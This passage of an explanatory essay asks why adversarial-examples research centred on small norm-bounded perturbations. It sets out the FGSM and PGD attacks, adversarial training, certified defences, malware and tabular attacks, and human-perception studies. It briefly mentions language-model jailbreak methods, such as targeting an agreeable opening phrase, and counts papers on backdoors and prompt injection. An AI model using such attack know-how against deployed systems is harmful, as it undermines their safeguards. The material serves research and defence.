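| "Backdoor" or a form of "poison" | Planting hidden behaviour in a model, or corrupting its training data or the documents it consults | 30 |
| "Jailbreak" | Getting a model to break its safety rules | 12 |
| "Prompt injection" | Hiding instructions in material that a model reads | 11 |
| "Adversarial examples" | Inputs designed to cause errors | 4 |

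The first three rows cover 52 different papers, or 23 per cent of the month's total. Research on other problems makes up at least this share, because many titles describe such work in different words. One paper is about camouflage clothing that hides people from cameras, another is about label-flipping (a way of corrupting training data), and several are about malware or network intrusion. Only four papers use the phrase "adversarial examples", even though the list is named after it, and one of those is about physical objects in thermal images.

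Some researchers still work in the older style. August's titles include several new versions of adversarial training, a defence against attacks in more than one norm, and a method that protects faces from manipulation with "imperceptible" changes. Most titles are less clear about the size of the perturbation. "Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems", for example, is about software that reads printed text, and could describe either invisible changes to a scanned page or a conspicuous smudge.

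One paper on backdoors scored 96 per cent and one on poisoning 94 per cent, so their wording must closely resemble that of papers Carlini had included. His original list of 13,697 papers probably also covers much more than small perturbations.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that small perturbations were the most commonly studied problem in research on adversarial examples from 2014 to 2022. The evidence is strongest for defences of image classifiers up to mid-2018, where Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules themselves. For later years and for papers on attacks, it is less direct, consisting mainly of the judgement of Croce and colleagues, the influence of two founding papers and the large share of research on images. All of this supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't support a figure such as 70 or 90 per cent. The 72 per cent from the citation clusters is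 one cluster's share of research on robustness, not the share of small perturbations.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 does not show that small perturbations still dominate. Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the field had shifted towards large language models, for which researchers rarely limit the size of the attacker's input. The titles from August 2026 fit that description. The number of papers on small perturbations may still have held steady or grown, even if their share of a growing field fell.

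Someone could settle the question by drawing a random sample of papers for each year from Carlini's list and its continuation, and reading how each attack or defence was tested. After excluding papers on other subjects, such as poisoned training data, the reader would record whether the attacker had to start from a given input, whether a norm limited the change, and how large a change was allowed. Papers that tested several kinds of attack would need a separate category, since a norm-limited test may be only a small part of the work. Two people should code the papers independently, because many authors don't state the rules for the attacker. With 200 relevant papers sampled per year, the estimated share would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true share.

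## Why the problem is easy to state and to automate

Yuxi_Liu's LessWrong post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* (29 August 2019) says that small perturbations became a popular research problem partly because the problem is easy to start on. Most of the post summarises a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, which argued that these attacks had little practical value. The critique led Liu to ask why researchers had worked on them so much, and why the papers were so fun to read.

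Liu first suggested that small-perturbation attacks drew people in because they are fun. It is funny to see a change too small to notice send an impressive machine badly wrong, and it confirms a comforting belief that people are superior to machines. Liu thought there had to be more to it and suggested that the attacks are also easy. One short equation defines them, and a researcher needs no knowledge of the application.

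The post calls these ideas speculation and gives no evidence for them. Testing the claim about fun would take a survey of researchers or readers. The other two claims can be checked mathematically, but even if the problem is easy, people may have chosen it for other reasons. Gilmer and colleagues, however, think the number of papers that use norm limits shows how much measurable rules help follow-up research.

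### What a norm limit spares the researcher

Before testing a photo classifier against attack, a researcher has to decide the correct label for each altered picture, which altered pictures count as valid, what the attacker wants, and how to search for a harmful change. Limiting the size of the change, as measured by a norm, settles most of these questions.

Automation saves the most work on labeling, because each altered picture keeps the label of its original. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and adversarial training makes a new altered copy of each one on every pass through the data. A hundred passes produce five million new pictures without anyone having to look at them.

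An original image's label can safely be copied to its perturbed version only while the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier could tell a cat from a dog.

Keeping inputs valid is almost as easy. Any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a picture, so the software only has to keep values in that range. The researcher also doesn't need to know who would attack the system or why, because the standard rules put no penalty on changes within the size limit and count every wrong answer as a success. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose how heavily their 2004 spam model would penalize the spammer for each added word.

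Other limits can take more work, even for pictures. For their background attack on handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues first had to define the background. Their rule protected every pixel within a distance of 2 from any pixel brighter than 0.7. They tailored it to one collection of digits and suggested that an attacker could mark out the background of other pictures by hand. The digits and the network were the same as in tests under the standard rules, so the extra work came from the rules alone. Their random-line attack was less laborious because it needed no gradient and no knowledge of the network, though someone still had to be confident that a line does not turn one digit into another.

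### From a gradient to an attack

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes four steps:

1. Run the picture x through the network and compute the loss for its correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient for the pixel values.
3. Keep only the signs: +1 where raising the value would increase the loss, −1 where lowering it would.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the picture.

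$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Only the first two steps take much computation, and the software that trains the network already performs both.

Step 3 discards the sizes because, under an L∞ limit, each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attacker could do no better than to move every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. Under an L2 limit, the values share one allowance, so the best change is proportional to the gradient. A researcher can switch between the two norms by changing a line of code.

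A linear classifier shows why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255. Each change can then lower the score by 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, which is negligible. But the attacker can choose all the signs so that the changes add up:

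$$3072 \times 0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.93.$$

If the signs are random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.035.$$

The chosen change is about 55 times as effective as the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a score of 1 means a 73 per cent probability that the picture shows a cat. Random signs typically move that probability by less than one percentage point, while the chosen signs reduce it to 28 per cent.

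Goodfellow and colleagues put this in general form. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. They also tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of digits altered with ε set to 0.25. For a classifier of this kind, the fast method finds the most damaging change exactly.

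### Repeating the attack and training on the results

A neural network is not linear, so the gradient at the original picture can be a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Mądry and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a small amount, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
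3. If any value is now more than ε from where it was in the original picture, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

where Π is the "projection" in step 3. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven rounds that each moved every value by two levels of brightness, within a total limit of eight.

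A norm also makes the projection easy. Under an L∞ limit, the software checks each value separately and clips it if it is out of range. If the rule were instead that viewers must still be able to follow a boxing match, no formula would give the nearest permitted video.

A search like this can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a much worse picture lies elsewhere within the budget. To see how often this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test pictures. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses, and none reached a far higher loss than the rest. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated, more harmful points might exist that such a search would miss.

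Adversarial training runs this attack during training. For each batch of pictures, the software attacks the network with its current parameters, computes the loss on the altered pictures, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. With seven rounds of attack, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

The worst change for each picture shifts whenever the parameters do, so it is not obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the software can ignore the shift, because the direction that lowers the loss at the current worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks usually have sharp corners and the search finds only approximate worst points. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked pictures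 still fell steadily.

Random noise is a poor substitute for the attack in training. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel. That network still misclassified 86.2 per cent of attacked digits, compared with 17.9 per cent for the network trained on attacked ones. The noisy digits were hardly more difficult than the originals because random changes mostly cancel out, as the linear example shows.

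The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* jokes about using one technique, following gradients, to train the network, attack it and then defend it. Liu's claims that the problem is easy to state and easy to automate both hold for images. The problem can be written as an equation, and code that attacks a digit classifier needs hardly any changes to attack a classifier of birds or road signs. The main judgement left for each application is how much an image can change without changing the correct answer.

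### Programs and text

Attacking a malware detector takes more than a gradient calculation. The detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as which permissions an app requests and which functions it calls. The attacker can use gradients to find a list that would fool the detector, but must then produce a program with those features, which is difficult. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem, and Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) discuss it in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem hardly arises with photographs, because changing the pixel values changes the picture directly.

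A simple case is a malware detector that looks for certain short byte sequences. According to *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020), there are many ways to add such a sequence to a program, and some of them break the program or change what it does. Changing one feature can also change others that the attacker wanted to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

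They list four things that anyone designing a realistic attack has to specify. A comparison of photographs and programs shows how many of them a norm limit takes care of:

| What to specify | Photographs | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the attacker can make | Any pixel value from 0 to 255 | For example, adding function calls that do nothing |
| What must stay the same | The correct label, which a small budget is supposed to protect | The malicious behaviour, which takes tests to confirm |
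| What makes the result look genuine | A small budget again | Code that looks as if a person wrote it, which may take a person to judge |
| Ordinary processing the attack must survive | Compression or filtering, which the standard rules leave out | Removal of code that never runs |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define "the same behaviour" as passing a chosen set of tests.

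They also showed that such attacks can be automated. Their attack transplants code into malicious Android apps, using a collection of about 170,000 apps, and it evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Producing one working app took a few minutes on average, and they made thousands. But the method depends on detailed knowledge of how Android programs are built. Earlier attacks had missed some of those details. One added features that ordinary checks for unused permissions could have removed, and another left traces that simple tools could detect.

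Much malware research avoided the difficulty by altering only the list of features. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) notes that such attacks are easier because they only change numbers. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) says research on evading malware detectors began this way. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) calls the gradient-based versions impractical because the altered list may not match any working program. The shortcut is sometimes a fair approximation. Preliminary experiments in *PAD* (2023) found that side-effect features did not noticeably weaken attacks that used one refined set of Android features.

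Pierazzi and colleagues report that more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning had appeared over the previous six years. About 40 concerned malware, and many of those worked only with features. The frequent use of this shortcut is better evidence for Liu's explanation than the small number of malware papers, which could simply mean that few machine-learning researchers know much about malware. Researchers who had chosen a security application still often worked on the version that required the least knowledge of it.

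Text poses a different problem because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. No word is 3 per cent of the way from "good" to "bad", and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients are less useful when the input consists of separate symbols. Researchers attacking chatbots often replace the real goal, a harmful answer, with a measurable one, such as making the reply begin with an agreeable phrase. Even then, the search is so inefficient that it is close to random guessing. People writing attacks by hand still find better ones than software does, although software outperformed people at attacking image classifiers.

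Attacks on chatbots are also harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, where a program only has to compare two labels. Researchers have to decide whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and they usually give that job to another language model. Rando and colleagues report that many of these automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless.

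Some researchers want to return to more convenient problems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for this in its title, and predicts that many researchers will be unable to check other people's defences because language models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Such complaints suggest that specialists value a clear problem. But the shift towards language models, which Rando and colleagues also describe, is evidence that convenience isn't the whole explanation. Many researchers moved to a problem that was harder to define, automate and score, presumably because the models had become important.

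### Tables of data as a rough test

Tabular data, such as a bank's loan applications or a hospital's test results, allow a rough test of Liu's explanation. They consist of numbers and categories, so gradients are often available, but each table has its own rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of rules. Some entries, such as a date of birth, cannot change. Others must have the right type and range, so an age can't be negative. Entries may also depend on each other, as when total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. A small change can also alter the right answer. If an applicant's status goes from "employed" to "unemployed", only one entry changes, but the bank may be right to refuse the loan.

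If researchers prefer problems that need no knowledge of the application, there should be fewer attacks on tables than on images, and the attacks on tables should have less in common with each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 53 papers that introduced new attacks on tabular models, the earliest from 2018, while Carlini's list had more than 13,000 entries by 2025. The tabular papers appeared in 46 venues. In 14 of the papers, researchers wrote out the relationships between table entries by hand.

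This fits the explanation, but the comparison is far from fair:

- Carlini's list includes defences and many other topics, while the review left out papers that mainly concerned defences or that used existing attacks.
- The main search required the phrase "tabular data", which a paper on fraud or network intrusion may never use. It produced only 22 of the 53 papers, and the other 31 came from following citations and a further search by hand, so there are probably more that the review missed.
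- Research on neural networks in general has concentrated on images and text, so there would be fewer papers on attacking tabular models even if the attacks were equally easy.
- The number of venues may reflect the range of applications, since specialists in finance and in computer networks publish in different places.

Some of the review's findings don't fit Liu's explanation so well. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks, 13 adapted attacks on images, usually by adding a step to repair entries that broke the rules or a penalty for breaking them. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough. Special rules were therefore less of an obstacle than Liu's explanation implies. In 34 of the 53 studies, the attack's objective included a norm, although Dyrmishi and colleagues consider norms a poor guide to whether a changed table still means the same thing.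 The short equation was attractive enough for researchers to use it even where it suited the data less well.

Running such attacks can take little effort. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) converted records of network traffic into up to 123 numerical features. They then used a standard software library to run the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a close relative of the two on network intrusion detectors in about 2,200 configurations. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew from 30 to 123, which is consistent with the linear example, although in several cases the success rate first fell as the number grew from 12 to 30.

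elShehaby and Matrawy assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can set the features directly. They acknowledge that this is highly unrealistic, because outsiders normally can't even query such a system, and present it as a deliberately harsh test. Some of the 123 numbers are yes-or-no codes for categories. Unless a rule prevents it, an attack designed for pixels can change one of these codes from 0 to 0.1, a value that no network traffic could produce.

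### Limits that allow proofs

A norm limit also makes it possible to prove that a defence works. In the linear example, no change within the budget can move the score by more than 1.93, so any picture that scores above 1.93 will remain a "cat" under every permitted change. This can be established without running an attack. The general bound is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the L2 norm, it is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the common L2 budget of 0.5, the score in the example can move by at most 0.55.

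For a neural network, one approach is to apply this reasoning layer by layer. Each pixel starts with a range of possible values, from ε below the original to ε above. The software calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could produce, then uses those as the ranges for the next layer. If the lowest possible final score for "cat" is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the answer. Because the method assumes that all the units could reach their worst values together, it may fail to certify a picture that is safe.

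Randomised smoothing, a certified defence from 2019 that Rando and colleagues cite, works differently. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes a vote. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would vote for the winning class, no change with an L2 size below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the protected distance is about 0.58. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The proof needs to know nothing about how the network works, but it does need the attacker's limit to be a distance.

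A norm limit on changes to an input has a precise mathematical description, unlike the set of all programs that would still steal someone's passwords. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for chatbots, because researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer and no bound on what a user may type. Researchers who wanted to prove theorems about defences therefore had a reason to keep the norm limit even if they doubted that attackers would respect it, though their proofs cover only changes within the limit.

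### Easy to attempt, hard to measure

The problem is much easier to state than to solve. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that measuring robustness exactly under a norm limit is NP-hard in general. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those.

Finding the most harmful change is hard partly because of how networks calculate. A common type of unit is off, and outputs zero, when its total input is negative. When the total is positive, the unit is on and passes it along unchanged. If we knew which units were on, we could treat the network as a linear model, and finding the most harmful change would be routine. But 20 units can have more than a million patterns of on and off, and 100 units can have more than 10³⁰. Keeping the change small rules out many of these patterns, but in the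 worst case far too many remain to check.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so gradient attacks could still be accurate for the networks people use. The 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues are some evidence of this, but their main CIFAR-10 results show how much the measured robustness depends on the effort put into the attack. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3 per cent of untouched pictures correctly. With the same budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 per cent under seven rounds of projected gradient descent and 45.8 per cent under twenty. A researcher who stopped after the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

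Some reported scores are impossible. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy against an attacker with a budget of 0.7, where the full range was 1. That attacker can turn every picture grey, so no classifier could do better than always giving the same answer. The attack used in the paper must have missed nearly all of the harmful changes. Gilmer and colleagues recommend looking for a related warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against an attacker with more knowledge or freedom than against one with less. The stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one, so the search for the stronger attack must have been inadequate.

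These difficulties don't contradict Liu's explanation, because they arise after a researcher already has a score. Anyone with a trained network can run an attack and get one. It may take an expert who studies that particular defence to discover that the score is wrong, as happened with at least 18 published defences by mid-2018. A researcher who wants to attack a malware detector with working programs faces the hard part before there is any score to report.

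## What experiments on networks and on human viewers show

Researchers gave reasons besides convenience for studying small perturbations, and experiments can test two of them. One is that small perturbations reveal how neural networks work. The other is that people would miss a change with a small norm. Either could be true without the other. For example, a perturbation that anyone could see can still teach researchers something about a network.

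### Training pictures with the wrong labels

After Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in 2013, most researchers treated it as a fault in the networks, perhaps caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were using real patterns, invisible to people, in the pictures.

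A feature, in their sense, is any number that can be computed from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Suppose that there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

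$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it makes no distinction between the two kinds.

An example with invented numbers shows why a network would rely on a fragile feature. One feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, fragile feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow independent bell curves, the first alone classifies 84 per cent of pictures correctly and the second 98 per cent. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40, so a typical cat scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. An attacker who lowers the second feature by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, which changes the classification to "dog". Lowering the first feature by the same amount would leave a score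 of 4.8. The attack would hardly affect a classifier that ignored the fragile feature, but that classifier would be right only 84 per cent of the time, instead of almost 99.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbations could teach a network the right answers:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
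2. Pick a new class for each training picture, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every dog becomes a "frog" and every truck an "airplane".
3. Run 100 rounds of projected gradient descent to push the network towards the new class, changing the picture by no more than 0.5 in L2.
4. Label the altered picture with the new class. A person sees an ordinary dog with the label "frog".
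5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

They did the same with larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, with an L2 budget of 3. The new networks had these accuracies on normal test pictures:

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
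| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, with perturbations to match | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted by one class, with perturbations to match | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the network got 43.7 per cent of normal pictures right, more than four times the rate of random guessing. If it had learned from what people can see in the shifted set, it would have called dogs frogs and got nearly every normal picture wrong. The perturbations that push a picture towards "frog" must therefore contain something that real photographs of frogs also contain.

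This experiment needs small perturbations, because the result would have been unremarkable if they had been large enough to draw a visible frog. The reason for limiting their size is scientific and has nothing to do with hiding the change from anyone.

### A training set that makes networks robust

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, which is the list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each training picture, they altered a different, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same list, then gave it the training picture's label. In principle, the altered picture contained only the features that the adversarially trained network used. As a control, they built a second set of pictures in the same way with an ordinary network.

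| Network | Normal pictures | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on the "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second network withstood many attacks that defeated the first, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the network and the training method. The gap between the second and last rows shows that filtering the data provides only part of the robustness that adversarial training does.

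The same theory could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If fragile features are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted set. Attacks made against the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from that set.

### What other researchers made of it

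The online journal Distill invited comments on the paper and published six, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced the experiment that used wrong labels, and nobody reported a failed replication.

Goh then tested a more mundane explanation. When the labels are random, a perturbation towards "frog" might add a faint trace of something visible, such as green, and a network could learn from that trace because the rest of the picture gives no consistent clue. For *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. On the random-label set it reached 23.5 per cent on normal pictures, well above chance, so some of the original result probably came from such traces. On the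 shifted set, where the visible features point to the wrong answer, it reached only 6.81 per cent, which is below chance. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the original accuracy on that set.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels. A new network trained only on an older network's mistakes, or on its answers to unrelated pictures, also did well on the real test. This suggests the new network is partly copying the old one. Ilyas's group accepted the comparison but argued that copying could help on normal pictures only if the copied features were useful there.

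The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who designed perturbations that fool one network without using features that other networks share. At each step, the attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class and ten other networks towards the right one. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, it fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the intended wrong answer only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the usual attack. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would have from the same set, and scored 2.5 per cent on normal pictures.

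He also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

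Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the data. They still claim that removing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use fragile features. Both sets of experiments support this claim, which is narrower than the title of their original paper.

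Researchers have continued to argue over what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as natural image features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of network weights.

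### Crowded features and untrained networks

A different explanation starts from how networks store information. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take up the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. This is called superposition. It works because any one picture contains few of the features, but they have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can exploit the overlap. If a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 50 others, raising all 50 by 0.1 adds

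$$50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$$

to its apparent strength, as though it were fully present. As in a linear classifier, many negligible effects add up because the attacker chooses them all.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where features pair up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

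The evidence from realistic networks is weaker, because nobody can directly measure or adjust their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. These worked better on image networks that had undergone adversarial training, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Some other difference between the networks could explain this, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

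Some vulnerability arises before a network has learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the type most often used for images, with random weights and no training. Such a network outputs a number, and its sign is the answer. They proved that, for a given input, a single gradient step flips the sign with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For typical inputs, the length of the step is of the order of

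$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the number of input values. With 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so the change is roughly a fiftieth of the picture's own length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. No attack could do much better in general, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of about this size.

The main idea of the proof is short. With high probability, three things hold: the output is no larger than some constant a, the gradient is at least C long, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more over that distance, and an attacker who follows it lowers the output by at least

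$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which is enough to change its sign. (A negative output works the same way in reverse.) Most of the paper goes into proving the three facts and extending the argument to a single step.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and units that respond smoothly, which excludes the common on-or-off unit. It also doesn't describe trained networks, and adversarial training shows that training can remove part of the weakness. But a random network has not been trained on photographs, so useful patterns in photographs cannot explain its fragility, and patterns in the data are at most one source of the problem in general.

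There is therefore a good scientific case for studying small perturbations. Experiments on them have produced surprising results, and critics in one dispute changed their minds after running those experiments. Research on them was still producing new theorems in 2026, and researchers have not yet agreed on an explanation. Most of these findings came after the surge of interest and cannot have caused it, though the puzzle itself could have attracted people earlier. None of this work involves an attacker with anything to gain, so it can explain why researchers found small perturbations interesting, but it doesn't support the claim that they threaten deployed systems.

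### Moving a picture by one pixel

The second reason depends on human perception. A small norm can stand for what people fail to notice only if the changes that look small to people are the same ones that have small norms.

A simple picture breaks the first half of this rule. Take a grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels, made of alternating black and white columns, with black as 0 and white as 1. Now move everything one pixel to the right and let the pattern continue at the left edge. It still looks like fine vertical stripes, and few people would see a difference unless they compared the edges. But every black pixel has become white and every white one black. All 1,024 values have changed, each by the full range, so the straight-line distance is

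$$\sqrt{1024 \times 1^2} = 32.$$

This is the largest possible distance between two pictures of this size. Drawing a white line one pixel wide across an all-black picture is an obvious change, but it alters only 32 values and gives a distance of √32, or about 5.7. The shift is not obvious, even though its distance is more than five times as large.

The stripes are an extreme case, but ordinary photographs behave similarly. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two colour photographs that other researchers had slightly moved and rotated. These changes made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck, though the pictures looked much the same to a person. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, one of them by 0.87 or more, and the L2 distance was at least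 15.83. The usual L2 limit for such pictures is 0.5.

### When people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice a change to an image. Viewers looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step until the picture was just noticeably different from the original. Each animal had ten kinds of alteration, including two standard attacks, coloured dots, and rectangles of various sizes. The researchers recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

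Viewers did not judge changes by L2 or L∞ distance alone, because the distance at which they noticed a change depended on the kind of alteration. On the macaw, the typical viewer noticed noise from projected gradient descent at an L2 distance of 1,049, measured in brightness steps, but noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey by the same amount only at 4,402. Averaged over the picture, those distances are about 2 and 8.5 steps per value. By L2 distance, people were about four times as sensitive to the attack as to the even shift. In L∞, the typical viewer noticed a small altered rectangle on the cat at 35 steps and a larger one at 12.

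Another comparison shows a problem with every norm of this kind. One alteration changed 288 red values scattered over the cat picture, and another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. Every such norm gives the two alterations the same size, because they change the same number of values by the same amount. But the typical viewer noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one at 62, presumably because people look at eyes.

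Sen and colleagues also tried three more elaborate measures, including one designed to predict how people judge image quality, but none fitted the viewers' judgments. The closest match was the rarely used 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root. The study used only three photographs, so that ranking may not hold for others. The viewers could also return to the original picture at any time, which someone inspecting suspicious images often cannot do. Despite these limitations, the results still count against the usual norms, because a single clear mismatch is enough to refute the idea that people follow one of them. In a smaller study, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the altered images closest to an original, and their choices differed from a ranking by the sum of the changes.

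Few researchers seem to have checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and all 27 had more than 100 citations. About a fifth of those 27 assumed the match without evidence, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

### Changes within the budget that alter the picture's meaning

The standard rules require only that the correct answer stays the same. Sharif and colleagues tested this by asking 399 people to say what pictures showed. The three sets were unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a network, and pictures altered to fool people as well. Each person saw only one set, so having seen another version of a picture could not influence anyone's answer. The two altered sets were at similar or identical distances from the originals.

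| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
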